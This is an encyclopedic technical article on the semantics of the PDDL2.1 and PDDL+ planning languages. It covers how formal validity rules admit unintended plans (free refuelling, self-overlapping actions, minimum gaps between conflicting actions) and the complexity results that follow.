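# Zeno behaviour and semantic loopholes in temporal and numeric planning models

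## Plans, time and numbers in the PDDL languages

In automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program called a planner receives a description of a situation, the available actions and a goal, and looks for actions that reach the goal. Many researchers write these descriptions in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. PDDL2.1 (2003) added numbers and actions with duration, and PDDL+ (2006) added physical changes that happen on their own. Both extensions have exact rules for when a plan is valid, but these rules allow some plans that no modeller intended and no machine could carry out.

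*PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011; the date is that of the archived copy), the original definition of the language, was written for the 2002 planning competition and includes a small example about refuelling. A flight burns fuel at a steady rate and requires a fuel level of at least zero throughout. A second action, midair-refuel, requires only that the plane is in flight, and its only effect is to fill the tank. It takes no time and uses up nothing, and the model contains no tanker aircraft. Suppose the tank holds 100 units and the plane burns 10 an hour. A planner can still schedule a 35-hour flight that takes off at hour 1 and refuels at hours 10, 19 and 28. The plane has 10 units left before each refuelling and lands at hour 36 with 20, and the plan satisfies every rule of the language. With more refuelling, the plane can fly any distance. Fox and Long used the example to show that the rules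 get the arithmetic right when a tank drains continuously and is refilled on the way, and the missing tanker does not matter for that purpose.

### States, actions and numbers

A *state* in PDDL2.1 consists of a time, a set of facts that hold at that time (such as plane 1 being in Paris), and a value for every *numeric fluent*. Facts outside the set count as false. A numeric fluent is a number that actions can read and change, such as the fuel level of plane 1. It may have no value at first, and any comparison that involves it then fails.

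An *action* has a *precondition*, which must hold for the action to happen, and *effects*, which add facts, delete facts or change fluents. A *goal* is a condition on the final state. Modellers write actions with parameters (any plane, any two airports), and replacing each parameter with a particular object gives a *ground action*. Numbers cannot be parameters. This keeps the set of ground actions finite, but a modeller who wants a plane to fly at a chosen altitude has to supply a finite list of altitudes.

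Numeric effects can replace a fluent's value (`assign`), add to it (`increase`), subtract from it (`decrease`), multiply it or divide it. The amounts always come from the state before the action. For example, an action that empties one jug into another sets the first jug to 0 and adds its old contents to the second, so no water is lost. A fluent can take any real value, so a fuel level stays within the tank's capacity only if the modeller writes conditions and effects that keep it there.

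### Actions that take time

The actions so far are instantaneous. A *durative action* lasts for an interval. This one, adapted from Fox and Long with some names changed, lets a planetary rover recharge its battery from sunlight:

```
(:durative-action recharge
 :parameters (?r - rover ?p - place)
 :duration (= ?duration (charge-time ?r))
 :condition (and (at start (located ?r ?p))
                 (at start (sunlit ?p))
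                 (at start (<= (energy ?r) (max-energy ?r)))
                 (over all (located ?r ?p)))
 :effect (at end (increase (energy ?r)
                           (* ?duration (charge-rate ?r)))))
```

The `:parameters` line introduces a rover and a place; a question mark denotes a parameter. The `:duration` line sets the action's length to a number stored for that rover. At the start, the rover must be at the place, the sun must be shining there, and the battery must hold no more than its maximum. The `over all` line requires the rover to stay at the place between start and end. At the end, the energy rises in one jump by the duration times the charging rate.

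A real battery fills gradually, and the jump in charge is a deliberate simplification. Fox and Long recommend that modellers record consumption at the start of an action and production at its end, so that no parallel action can use energy before it has been produced. However, the action lets the rover go on charging at the full rate after dusk, because the sun has to shine only at the start. The battery check also applies only at the start, so a full battery can begin another charge and finish far above its maximum. Fox and Long note that enforcing the battery's capacity would need a second fluent for free storage space, which charging would use up at the start.

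Fox and Long give durative actions a formal meaning by splitting each one into parts. The start conditions and start effects form one instantaneous action, and the end conditions and end effects form another; later authors call these *snap actions*. The `over all` condition, or *invariant*, becomes a separate check with no effects. This check covers the interval without its end points, so a truck that must stay put during loading can drive off at the instant loading finishes, unless the modeller repeats the condition under `at end`.

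### Changes at the same instant

A *happening* is a time point at which one or more discrete changes occur, or the set of those changes. The official semantics of PDDL2.1 treats time as dense, which means that there is always another moment between any two (Gigante, Micheli and colleagues, 2020, *Decidability and Complexity of Action-Based Temporal Planning over Dense Time*).

Several instantaneous actions may share a happening only if no two of them conflict. Planning researchers call conflicting actions *mutex*, short for mutually exclusive. For an action *a*, let Pre(a) be the facts that its precondition mentions, Add(a) and Del(a) the facts that it adds and deletes, R(a) the fluents that it reads, W(a) the fluents that it writes, and W⁺(a) the ones that it writes only by `increase` or `decrease`. Then *a* and *b* are free of conflict if these conditions hold, both as they stand and with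 *a* and *b* exchanged:

```
Pre(a) ∩ (Add(b) ∪ Del(b)) = ∅
Add(a) ∩ Del(b) = ∅
R(a) ∩ W(b) = ∅
W(a) ∩ W(b) ⊆ W⁺(a) ∩ W⁺(b)
```

Fox and Long call the ban on reading what another action is changing *no moving targets*, and they apply it strictly. Suppose action A needs P and replaces it with Q, while action B needs "P or Q". B's condition is true both before and after A, yet the two actions conflict. Fox and Long argue that an instantaneous change stands for a real transition that takes some time, and that a plan should not rely on a value during that transition. The strict rule also makes conflicts quick to check, since a program only has to compare sets and need not try different orders of execution.

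The last condition still allows two actions to change the same fluent at the same instant if both only add or subtract, because their order then makes no difference. The formula in Fox and Long's paper has a union where the version above has an intersection. Taken literally, the union would let one action assign 0 to a fuel level while another increases it by 10, and the result could be 0 or 10. Their accompanying explanation makes clear that both updates must be additive.

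The rover's drive action checks at its start that there is enough energy for the whole trip, and subtracts that energy at the same moment. Under the rule, the end of `recharge` and the start of the drive must occur at different times, because one changes the energy level that the other checks. Without the check, they could occur at the same time, because one would only add energy and the other would only subtract it.

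### When a plan is valid

A *plan* is a finite set of ground actions. Each action has a start time, and durative actions also have a duration. Times are rational numbers, and every start time must be greater than 0, because the initial state has to last for some interval before anything changes it.

To check a plan, a validator replaces each durative action with its two snap actions and adds an invariant check halfway between every two neighbouring happenings from the action's start to its end. It then goes through the happenings in order of time. At each one, every precondition must hold in the state just before, and no two actions may conflict. The validator then removes all deleted facts, adds all added facts and applies the numeric updates to get the next state. The plan is valid if no step fails and the goal holds in the last state. Every action that starts must also end within the plan,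 even if only its start is useful.

Suppose the rover has 20 units of energy, charges from time 1 to time 5 at 10 units an hour, and then starts a three-hour drive that uses 50. If the drive starts at 5.001, the happenings are at 1, 5, 5.001 and 8.001, and the check that the rover has stayed put is at 3. The energy jumps to 60 at time 5 and the drive subtracts 50 at 5.001, so the plan is valid. If the drive starts at exactly 5, the plan fails because the end of charging conflicts with the start of the drive, and because the drive's energy check applies to the state before the happening, when the battery still holds 20.

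For plans without numbers, Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, give a shorter definition of validity that omits the midpoint checks. They used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove it equivalent to a definition modelled closely on Fox and Long's. Micheli, Scala and Valentini (2026), in *Compiling Temporal Numeric Planning into Discrete PDDL+*, define validity for plans with numbers by six conditions. Five follow the outline above. The other, which Fox and Long's definition does not include, forbids an action from overlapping with a copy of itself.

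### What the planner may do and what the world must do

In PDDL2.1 nothing changes unless an action in the plan changes it. PDDL+ gives up that restriction. Fox and Long (2011), in *Modelling Mixed Discrete-Continuous Domains for Planning*, the archived copy of the 2006 paper, introduce two constructs for changes outside the planner's control. A *process* is a continuous change that runs whenever its condition is true. Water on a lit burner warms at a certain rate, and if a second burner is lit the two rates add up. An *event* is an instantaneous change that the world must make as soon as the event's condition becomes true. Here is one of theirs, again with the names changed:

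```
(:event engine-explodes
 :parameters ()
 :precondition (and (running)
                    (>= (acceleration) 1)
                    (>= (speed) 100))
 :effect (and (not (running))
              (assign (acceleration) 0)
              (engine-blown)))
```

The empty `:parameters` line means that the event concerns no particular object, since the model has only one vehicle. The precondition requires that the engine is running, the acceleration is at least 1 and the speed is at least 100. The effect switches the engine off, sets the acceleration to 0 and records that the engine has blown. Switching the engine off makes the precondition false, so the event does not occur again.

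Apart from its first word, this code could define an action. A planner can choose whether and when to use an action whose precondition holds, but an event must happen as soon as its precondition is met. Once the vehicle reaches speed 100 with an acceleration of 1, the engine explodes before any time can pass or any action, even braking, can be taken. The planner can only avoid these conditions or make use of them.

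Plans in PDDL+ still list only actions, so they leave out much of what happens while they are carried out. Fox and Long's main example is a solar-powered planetary lander whose battery charges and discharges as the sun moves and the instruments switch on and off. In one illustration, the PDDL+ plan contains two actions, while a PDDL2.1 plan for the same activities needs 28 more just to simulate the battery and the sun. Checking whether the shorter plan is valid requires working out what its actions will cause to happen.

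Events can also set off other events at the same instant, and a badly built model can produce infinitely many of them in a finite time. This is called *Zeno behaviour*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite distance into infinitely many steps. The planning literature also uses the name for two unrelated things. *Temporal Planning with Continuous Change* (Penberthy and Weld, 1994) presented ZENO, a planner for actions over time and continuous change. ZenoTravel is a benchmark from the 2002 competition in which aeroplanes carry passengers between cities; *Probabilistic contingent planning based on HTN for high-quality plans* (2023) lists its five actions as board, debark, fly, zoom and refuel.

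### Semantic loopholes and where they come from

A *semantic loophole* is a gap between what a language's rules accept as a plan and what the modeller meant or a machine could execute. Who can repair it depends on whether the cause lies in the model, the language or a tool.

In the refuelling example, the modeller left out the tanker, and adding a limited supply of fuel would end the free flights. Such omissions are easy to make, even for the designers of a language. Fox and Long's PDDL2.1 paper has an action for loading a truck with a crane, which requires the crane to be empty at the start. No effect of the action removes the fact that the crane is empty. The lifts do not conflict with one another, so as printed, one crane can start lifting every crate in the yard at the same instant.

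Other loopholes come from the design of the language, so careful modelling of one domain does not remove their cause. PDDL2.1 requires only that the gap between conflicting actions be greater than zero, so the rover's drive could start a thousandth of an hour after charging ends, or a billionth, though no rover keeps time that finely. Fox and Long knew this and used a fixed minimum gap, ε, for automatic plan checking. The original definition also left some of these choices unsettled. In *Decidability and complexity of action-based temporal planning over dense time*, Gigante and Montanari (2022) study the minimum gap and the overlap of an action with itself, and describe the choices at the core of PDDL2.1 semantics as having been "vague until now".

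A tool can also depart from the language, on purpose or by accident, by rejecting valid plans or accepting invalid ones. Abdulaziz and Koller observe that VAL, the best-known program for checking PDDL plans, rejects otherwise valid plans if the user sets ε too large. *Real-World Planning with PDDL+ and Beyond* (Piotrowski and Perez, 2024) describes a planner called Nyx that tests the conditions of events only at fixed time steps. If a condition becomes true and then false again between two steps, Nyx misses an event that PDDL+ requires and may return an invalid plan.

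Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, openly depart from PDDL2.1. Their software, which certifies that a problem has no solution, treats an increase as assigning a fluent its old value plus some amount. Two increases of the same fluent at the same instant therefore conflict, although Fox and Long allow them. A problem whose only solutions need two such increases would be unsolvable for this software but solvable in PDDL2.1.

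A plan can surprise its modeller without exploiting a loophole. Fox and Long describe a dark basement with a coin on the floor and an agent who has one match. Striking the match is a durative action that lights the basement from its start until its end. The plan is to strike the match and pick up the coin while it burns, so it uses the action only for an effect that lasts a few seconds. A planner that applies an action's effects only at its end could not find this plan, because the basement would become light just as the match went out. A person in a real basement could follow the plan and get the coin, whereas the 35-hour flight could not be completed in reality because the tank runs dry at hour 11.

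## How far apart conflicting actions must be

When the basement holds one coin, the agent only has to pick it up while the match is burning. With a thousand coins, the number it can collect by the light of one match depends on how close together two conflicting actions may be. The original paper on PDDL2.1 contains two answers, one in its formal definitions and one in its advice on checking plans, and later authors disagree about which is part of the language.

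### Two rules

Gigante and Montanari define both rules precisely. In the version below, a and b are any two instantaneous actions in a plan, including the starts and ends of durative actions, and t(a) and t(b) are the times at which they occur:

```
non-zero separation:  if a and b conflict, then t(a) ≠ t(b)
ε-separation:         if a and b conflict, then |t(a) − t(b)| ≥ ε
```

The ε in the lower line is a positive number fixed in advance. Neither rule applies to actions that do not conflict, so these may happen at the same instant or a billionth of a second apart.

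Any plan that satisfies ε-separation also satisfies non-zero separation. Conversely, a plan that satisfies non-zero separation has finitely many actions, so it has a smallest gap between conflicting actions and satisfies ε-separation for every ε up to that gap. The main difference is therefore that under ε-separation the modeller fixes the minimum gap before planning begins, while under non-zero separation the planner can make the gaps as small as the problem requires.

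### What the text of PDDL2.1 requires

In the formal definitions, a happening has no defined result if two of its actions conflict. A happening contains only actions with exactly the same time, so conflicting actions at different times satisfy the definitions however close they are. Fox and Long also say in words that the separation must be "non-zero", and one of their examples relies on this. A cook wants to add an egg when a pan of water reaches 90 degrees, but the available heating action changes the temperature only at its end. The plan has to heat the water to 90 degrees with one action, add the egg, and finish the heating with another. Fox and Long write that there will be "non-zero, arbitrarily small, time gaps" between these steps.

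Fox and Long introduce ε later in the paper, where they discuss validating plans by computer, as a tolerance for arithmetic. If a plan is valid only when an action happens at time √2, a planner can print only a finite decimal approximation such as 1.41, so the printed plan is strictly invalid. Fox and Long accept such plans by checking numeric conditions only to within ε. They then use the same ε as the minimum gap between conflicting actions, which they call a compromise. They reason that if an executor (the person or machine that carries out the plan) checks conditions only to within ε, a plan should not depend on timing actions more precisely than that. The validation process fixed the value of ε, and planner developers learned of it informally. Fox and Long thought it might be better to let the designer of each domain choose the value.

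They also left open the problem that if times closer than ε count as the same, coinciding is no longer transitive. With ε = 0.01, an action at 1.000 coincides with one at 1.006, which coincides with one at 1.012, but the actions at 1.000 and 1.012 do not coincide.

Gigante and Montanari conclude that the formal specification requires only non-zero separation, that ε is there to make validation easier, and that nothing in the official semantics makes ε an input to the planner. *Validating Plans with Exogenous Events* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) instead presents ε as part of PDDL2.1 and explains it as the shortest time in which the executor can respond, although two of the three wrote the original definition. *Numerical Integration and Dynamic Discretization in Heuristic Search Planning over Hybrid Domains* (Ramirez, Scala and colleagues, 2017) uses ε as a name for the non-zero separation,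 so it does not distinguish the two rules. If actions may overlap with copies of themselves, the choice of rule determines whether any algorithm can always tell if a plan exists.

### One match and many coins

Suppose the match burns for exactly 5 seconds. The agent has one free hand, and has to pocket each coin before picking up the next. Both steps are instantaneous and both need light:

```
(:action pick-up
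 :parameters (?c - coin)
 :precondition (and (light) (hand-free) (on-floor ?c))
 :effect (and (not (hand-free)) (not (on-floor ?c))
              (holding ?c)))

(:action pocket
 :parameters (?c - coin)
 :precondition (and (light) (holding ?c))
 :effect (and (hand-free) (not (holding ?c))
              (in-pocket ?c)))
```

A plan has to alternate between the two actions, and each conflicts with the next because both change whether the hand is free. Both also conflict with the start of the match, which creates the light, and with its end, which removes it. With ε = 0.01 and time measured from the start of the match, the actions can occur at 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 4.99, for a total of 499 actions. Each coin takes two, so 249 coins reach the pocket, and the 250th is still in the agent's hand when the match goes out.

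In general, n such actions fit into D seconds if (n + 1)ε ≤ D. A problem with 300 coins needs 600 actions and 601 gaps, so it has no solution at ε = 0.01 but has one at ε = 0.008. Whether one match is enough therefore depends on ε, which is not part of the model.

Under non-zero separation, one match is enough to collect any finite number of coins. For N coins, the planner can build a valid plan by placing the 2N actions 5/(2N + 1) seconds apart, which is about 2.5 microseconds for a million coins. No plan collects infinitely many coins, because a plan is a finite set of actions.

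Whether the pick-up action requires a free hand matters more than either rule. In Fox and Long's own version of the basement, the action has no condition about hands. Two pick-ups of different coins then require the same fact, that there is light, but change different facts, so they do not conflict. All the pick-ups can happen at the same instant, whatever the value of ε, because ε applies only to actions that conflict. The model in which a crane lifts every crate in the yard at once has the same omission.

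### Problems with no shortest plan

The objective of a PDDL2.1 problem can be to find the plan that takes the least time. The coin problem above has a shortest plan, because the match always burns for 5 seconds and everything else happens while it burns. In Fox and Long's version, however, the agent can put the match out early, and the match may burn for any time greater than 0 and less than 5 seconds.

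Suppose the agent has to pick up one coin with this match. The pick-up conflicts with both the start and the end of the match, so it must happen strictly between them. Under ε-separation, the shortest plan lasts 2ε. Under non-zero separation, the match can burn for any d between 0 and 5 seconds, with the pick-up at d/2. Halving d always gives a shorter valid plan, so no plan is the shortest.

The same thing happens with fixed durations. The rover's three-hour drive has to start strictly after its charging ends at time 5, so the rover can finish at 8.1, 8.01 or 8.001 but not at 8, and there is no earliest finishing time. A plan has no minimum duration when two conflicting actions are next to each other on the chain of activities that determines how long it takes.

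Fox and Long call problems that have no best plan ill-defined. Their example scores plans by the vehicles' final fuel level and allows unlimited refuelling, so the score can grow indefinitely. The loss here is milder, because a planner can still guarantee a nearly shortest plan. For any margin, such as a millisecond, there is a plan within that margin of the limit.

ε-separation restores the minimum but adds ε for every conflict along the chain. With ε = 0.01 seconds, a sequence of 1,000 conflicting steps takes about 10 seconds even if every step is instantaneous, and a planner may prefer a worse plan because it contains fewer conflicts.

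Under both rules, a plan with a single instantaneous action still has no shortest version if its length counts from time 0, because Fox and Long require every action to start after time 0. Gigante and Montanari's definition allows actions at time 0, which removes the problem.

### The edges of a durative action

The gap rules concern what an action reads and changes at its start and end. The midpoint checks of `over all` conditions cover only the time in between. If an action runs from time 2 to time 6 and something else happens at time 3, the checks fall at 2.5 and 4.5. They cover the state between times 2 and 3 and the state between times 3 and 6, but not the state before time 2 or from time 6 onwards.

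The condition may therefore be false until the action starts, as long as the start makes it true. Fox and Long's action for heating water requires the pan to be heating throughout, and its own start makes this true. With continuous change, the condition can even be false at the moment the action starts. For example, an action that fills an empty tank can require the volume to be greater than zero throughout, although the volume is zero when it starts.

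A violation inside an action makes the plan invalid, however small the planner makes the gap between happenings. Suppose an action needs light throughout, and the light fails at time 4 and returns at 4.000001. A check falls halfway between these two happenings, when there is no light, so the plan is invalid.

Fox and Long considered including the end points in `over all` but decided against it, because modellers could then no longer express conditions that need to hold only between the end points, like the truck's in the loading example. A modeller who wants the end points as well has to write the condition three times, with `at start`, `over all` and `at end`. The gap rules then apply. Because the end of loading reads the truck's location and the departure changes it, the truck has to leave after loading ends, by at least ε or by any positive amount.

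The `over all` conditions of an action with zero duration are never checked. The original definition allows a duration of 0, and the start and end of such an action fall in the same happening. Suppose a rover's action `survey` may last any time from 0 upwards, requires sunlight `over all`, and records at its end that the place is surveyed. Any positive duration, even a microsecond, requires sunlight, but with a duration of 0 there is no interval to check, so the rover can survey the place at night.

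An action can do this only if its start and end do not conflict. A match of zero duration is invalid, because its start adds the light that its end deletes. The danger is easy to overlook because modellers do write durations with 0 as the lower limit. Howey and colleagues use one for an action that opens a tap further. It does no harm there, because all the action's effects build up over time, so a zero-length instance changes nothing. Gigante and Montanari close the loophole by requiring every duration to be greater than 0. This restricts modellers little, since they can still write an instantaneous change as an ordinary action.

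### A gap that the executor can manage

Fox and Long separate conflicting actions because they treat a plan as an instruction to an executor, and no executor can measure time with unlimited precision. They illustrate this with a bowl of soup that spills if only one side is lifted, but not if both are lifted together. In a logical treatment by Murray Shanahan, the lifts must happen at exactly the same moment, so the soup spills if one is slightly late. Fox and Long would have each lift start a tilt that takes some time to cause a spill, so that lifting the other side soon enough prevents it. The model then includes a tolerance that a person can meet.

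Taken seriously, this argument leads to a fixed minimum separation ε, which is more than the formal definitions require. An executor that cannot start two actions at exactly the same moment also cannot reliably start them in a given order a billionth of a second apart. Howey and colleagues understand the argument this way, but they exempt PDDL+ events because the world responds to changes without a reaction time.

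A plan that respects the fixed gap ε can still require perfect timing, even though ε represents the executor's limits. For example, the 499 actions in the basement fill the available time exactly. If one comes a thousandth of a second late, either the next gap is too short or all the later actions shift and the last one comes too close to the end of the match. Fox and Long mention a stricter approach from the study of automata, by Thomas Henzinger and colleagues, which accepts a sequence of timed steps only if all sequences within some small distance of it are also acceptable. Fox and Long did not adopt it because checking this is computationally intractable.

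A single ε also applies to the whole model. A plant might have valves that switch in a millisecond and trucks with human drivers. An ε long enough for the drivers rules out valve sequences that the controller can carry out, while one short enough for the valves lets a planner give the drivers instructions a millisecond apart.

### Any positive gap

Non-zero separation follows the formal definitions and does not require a value for ε. Gigante and Montanari point out that supplying the right ε in advance can be impractical, and that many planners do not divide time into steps. According to them, Shin and Davis noticed the ambiguity in 2005 and preferred non-zero separation for their planner, which translates planning problems into formulas for an automatic solver.

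This choice can be defended on the grounds that an engineer can check the plan afterwards, comparing its smallest gap with what the equipment can do. But nothing in the rule steers a planner towards larger gaps, and minimising the plan's duration favours smaller ones. An engineer who rejects a plan with gaps of 2.5 microseconds still doesn't know whether a plan with gaps of a second exists.

Cushing's 2012 doctoral thesis, *When is Temporal Planning Really Temporal?*, discusses the effect of both rules at length and from a philosophical angle. Gigante and Montanari note that it departs considerably from PDDL2.1's way of modelling and gives no complexity results.

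### Several actions in order at one instant

A third answer requires no gap between conflicting actions but still orders them. In Bacchus's planner TLPlan, several actions can share a time but take place one after another, each applied to the state that the previous one produced. Howey and colleagues report that McDermott proposed the same for his planner OPTOP. Ramirez and colleagues adopt it for FS+, a planner for problems that mix instantaneous and continuous change. In their language, any finite sequence of instantaneous actions may occur at one happening, whether or not the actions conflict.

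They give two reasons. They illustrate the first with a rocket engine that has a network of valves, where the alternative would be a very large number of separate actions, one for each combination of valve positions. They also argue that the gap belongs in the model when it is real. If a machine needs to cool down between two actions, the modeller can add a timer, a process that counts time, and make the later action wait for it. In their view, a modeller can therefore still express every real limit on the executor.

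Ordering the actions within an instant also restores a shortest plan. The rover can stop charging and then start driving, both at time 5, and finish at exactly 8, which plans with a gap between the two actions can only approach.

Fox and Long reject ordering actions within a single instant as "counter-intuitive" and, more importantly, as impossible to carry out, since no executor can perform actions both simultaneously and in a given order. Howey and colleagues accept several ordered happenings at one instant for events, but never for actions. The disagreement is about what a time in a plan means. If it is an instruction to act at that moment, Fox and Long are right. If it is a point in a model that rounds very short delays down to zero, an executor can carry out two ordered actions at time 5 by performing one straight after the other.

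Ordering alone gives no protection to a modeller who forgets a timer. Ramirez and colleagues' own example is a boat whose rudder can be set left, straight or right, and must be straight before it can move to either side. Nothing requires it to stay straight for any length of time, so a plan may set it from right to straight to left at one instant, and the requirement has no practical effect. Non-zero separation would be hardly better, because the rudder could be straight for only a nanosecond. With ε-separation it would stay straight for at least ε.

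In FS+, the problem description sets a minimum time between one happening and the next. This minimum applies between groups of actions, not within a group. It may be 0, and Ramirez and colleagues warn that this allows plans of infinite length.

### The commentaries of 2003

Five invited commentaries appeared with the PDDL2.1 journal paper in 2003, though the archived copies of four of them are dated 2011. Two of the commentators, Bacchus and McDermott, had proposed ordering actions within a single instant, but neither argued for this in his commentary.

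McDermott (2011), in *PDDL2.1 — The Art of the Possible?*, objects to durative actions as such. He prefers processes that run automatically whenever their conditions are true. He also doubts that inserting checks between happenings can be extended much further, because the right places for the checks will be harder to find in more complex models. Geffner (2011), in *PDDL 2.1*, comments on the choices made for time and concurrency and the balance between clear semantics and efficient computation.

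Boddy (2011), in *Imperfect Match*, comes closer to addressing boundaries. In the basic scheme, which he calls clean, conditions hold at the start of an interval or throughout it, effects occur at its end, and the interval has non-zero width and is open on the right. He says this scheme needs no special constraints, at least if the starts and ends are totally ordered, but that `at end` conditions spoil it. The non-zero width is Boddy's reading, since the formal definition also allows a width of zero.

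Bacchus (2003), in *The Power of Modeling*, considers both `over all` and `at end` unnecessary. In his alternative, the loading action adds a fact, `loading`, at its start and deletes it at its end, and the driving action requires this fact to be false. Under PDDL2.1's rules, driving then conflicts with the end of loading, because one depends on a fact that the other deletes, so the truck can no longer leave at the instant loading finishes. In TLPlan, where actions are ordered, it still can.

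A footnote in Smith's *The Case for Durative Actions* (2011) comes closest to discussing the required gap between conflicting actions. Smith describes a spacecraft that fires its thrusters briefly to start turning, coasts for several minutes, and fires again to stop. PDDL2.1 cannot place effects in the middle of an action, so he builds the turn from an outer action, `turn`, and three inner actions that must fill it. The end of `turn` requires a fact called `finished`, which the last firing supplies. If the firing supplied `finished` at its end, that end would conflict with the end of `turn`, and the firing would have to finish before `turn` does. Smith avoids this by supplying `finished` at the start of the last firing, before the turn has actually finished.

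The start of the turn has a similar conflict, which Smith does not mention. The start of `turn` checks the propellant and the start of the first firing uses some of it, so the firing must begin slightly later than the turn. But Smith sets the coasting time so that the three inner actions add up to exactly the length of `turn`. Any delay at the start pushes the last firing past the end of the turn, but the spacecraft must be turning throughout the firing. A single turn built this way therefore has no valid plan under either gap rule. The modeller has to shorten the coasting time by at least the size of the gap to fix this.

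In their 2006 paper on PDDL+, Fox and Long answer the commentaries on duration and continuous change. They argue that PDDL+ meets many of the objections by splitting a durative action into an action that starts a process, the process, and an action or event that stops it. In the section *PDDL+ versus PDDL2.1*, they reply to Bacchus that his proposal covers only change that depends on time, while PDDL+ also covers change that depends on other continuous quantities. Their answer on ordered actions is the one they gave earlier in the PDDL2.1 paper. Splitting durative actions does not settle how large the gap between conflicting actions should be, since the actions that start and stop processes can still conflict.

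### The same cases under each rule

The table applies the three rules to the cases above and to one new case, in which a single durative action picks up a coin and pockets it. The action takes exactly one second, keeps the hand busy from start to end, and needs light `over all`.

| Rule | Coins in 5 seconds, instantaneous steps | Coins in 5 seconds, one second each | Rover's earliest finish | Spacecraft turn |
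|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-separation, ε = 0.01 | 249 | 4 | 8.01 | no plan |
| Non-zero separation | any finite number | 4 | none (approaches 8) | no plan |
| Ordered actions at one instant | any finite number | 5 | 8 | has a plan |

With instantaneous steps, every rule accepts plans that no person could carry out. Raising ε to 0.5 would reduce 249 coins to 4, but it would also force half-second pauses between all other conflicting actions in the model. Once the action has a realistic duration, the results are 4 and 5 coins, and ε has little effect.

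The remaining difference arises because all the actions use the same hand. Five one-second actions fill the match's 5 seconds completely, and the end of each conflicts with the start of the next, so under either gap rule the fifth runs past the end of the match. If the modeller's one second already includes moving the hand to the next coin, the fifth action is feasible and the gap rules wrongly exclude it. If it does not, the ordered rule accepts a plan that fails because the match goes out before the fifth action ends.

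## Actions that overlap with copies of themselves

The one-second coin actions could not overlap because each kept the agent's only hand busy. Without a condition like this, durative actions in PDDL2.1 can overlap freely, and the formal definition makes no exception for two copies of the same ground action. An action *self-overlaps* if it starts while an earlier copy with the same parameters is still running. Rintanen remarks in *Complexity of Concurrent Temporal Planning* (2007, archived 2011) that the definition of the language does not make clear whether this is allowed. Several later papers forbid self-overlap, partly because modellers rarely intend it and partly because it makes planning much harder.

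### A hundred charges at once

Suppose a modeller writes a simpler version of the rover's recharge action:

```
(:durative-action recharge
 :parameters (?r - rover)
 :duration (= ?duration 10)
 :condition ()
 :effect (at end (increase (energy ?r) 5)))
```

A rover's charging action takes 10 hours and adds 5 units of energy at its end. A rover with an empty battery that needs 500 units has to charge 100 times. If each charge starts when the previous one ends, this takes 1,000 hours. But a planner can also start the first copy at hour 0.01, the next at 0.02, and so on up to the hundredth at 1.00. The copies then end between hours 10.01 and 11.00, and each adds 5 units, so the battery holds 500 units at hour 11.

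Nothing limits the number of copies. A million copies started a millionth of an hour apart also fit into the first hour, and they deliver 5 million units by hour 11. The gap rules do not prevent this, because none of these changes conflict. The start of the action reads and changes nothing, and its end only adds to the energy level, so the copies can start arbitrarily close together even if ε is large.

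Fox and Long's fuller recharge action has the same weakness, although it checks the battery level when it starts. All hundred copies start before the first one ends, so the battery is still at its initial level at every check.

The model leaves out the charger, which can serve only one rover at a time. The modeller can add it as a fact, `charger-free`, which is true at the beginning:

```
(:durative-action recharge
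 :parameters (?r - rover)
 :duration (= ?duration 10)
 :condition (at start (charger-free))
 :effect (and (at start (not (charger-free)))
              (at end (charger-free))
              (at end (increase (energy ?r) 5))))
```

The fact is false from the start of each charge to its end, so no other charge can start during that time, for the same rover or any other. The end of one charge now conflicts with the start of the next, because the start needs the fact that the end restores. With ε = 0.01, the 100 charges take 1,000 hours plus 99 gaps, or 1,000.99 hours.

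### When two copies count as overlapping

Let i and j be two different entries in a plan for the same ground action, with start times t and durations d. Two definitions of overlap are in use:

```
closed interval:     t(i) ≤ t(j) ≤ t(i) + d(i)
half-open interval:  t(i) ≤ t(j) < t(i) + d(i)
```

The closed and half-open definitions differ only if one copy starts at the exact instant another ends, which counts as an overlap under the closed definition but not under the half-open one. Gigante and Montanari use the closed interval. Their formula does not require entries i and j to differ, so taken literally it would make every action overlap with itself. Wang and Abdulaziz also use closed intervals but state that the two entries are distinct. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (Panjkovic, Cimatti and colleagues, 2025) adapts its model from Gigante and Montanari but uses the half-open definition.

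Micheli and colleagues require one copy to start strictly after the other ends, which amounts to the closed definition. Their printed condition omits the words "of the same action" and would forbid any two actions from overlapping, but the rest of the paper makes clear that they mean copies of the same action. Their translation from PDDL2.1 to PDDL+ gives every durative action a flag that is true while the action runs, and a copy can start only if the flag is false. But the end of an action resets the flag immediately, so a new copy can apparently start at the same instant if its start does not otherwise conflict with that end. If so, the translation allows one copy to start exactly when another ends, which the written condition forbids.

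The choice makes no difference to the repaired recharge action, because its end and start conflict and need a gap anyway. With the original action, 100 copies can run back to back in exactly 1,000 hours under the half-open definition. Under the closed definition, each copy has to start slightly after the previous one ends, even though the end and start do not conflict. If this delay can be arbitrarily small, there is again no shortest plan.

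Two copies can also start at the same instant. Fox and Long define a happening as a set of action names, and a set cannot contain the same name twice. If a plan lists `recharge` for the same rover a hundred times at time 1, with the same duration, the hundred starts count as one, and so do the hundred ends. The battery gains 5 units, whereas a program that applied each line of the plan separately would add 500. Starting each copy at a slightly different time makes them count separately, which is why the plan with hundredths of an hour works.

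Wang and Abdulaziz define a plan as a list, so repeated entries stay separate. Two identical charge entries therefore overlap, and the plan is invalid. Under Fox and Long's definition, the two entries count as one, so the same plan is valid but contains only one charge.

The copies collapse only if they have the same duration, because Fox and Long substitute the duration into the names of the start and end. If a recharge could last anywhere from 10 to 20 hours, copies with durations of 10, 10.01, 10.02 and so on would apparently have different names, and all of them could start at time 1.

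### How self-overlap changes the difficulty of planning

Self-overlap also affects how hard it is to decide whether a planning problem has a solution. A problem is in the class PSPACE if a program can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the length of the problem description, and in EXPSPACE if the memory may grow exponentially. The *complete* problems of a class are its hardest. A problem is *undecidable* if no program can give the right answer in every case. Classical planning, in which actions have no duration and happen one after another, is PSPACE-complete.

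| Self-overlap | Discrete time (Rintanen) | Dense time, ε-separation (Gigante and Montanari) | Dense time, non-zero separation (Gigante and Montanari) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Allowed | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | undecidable |

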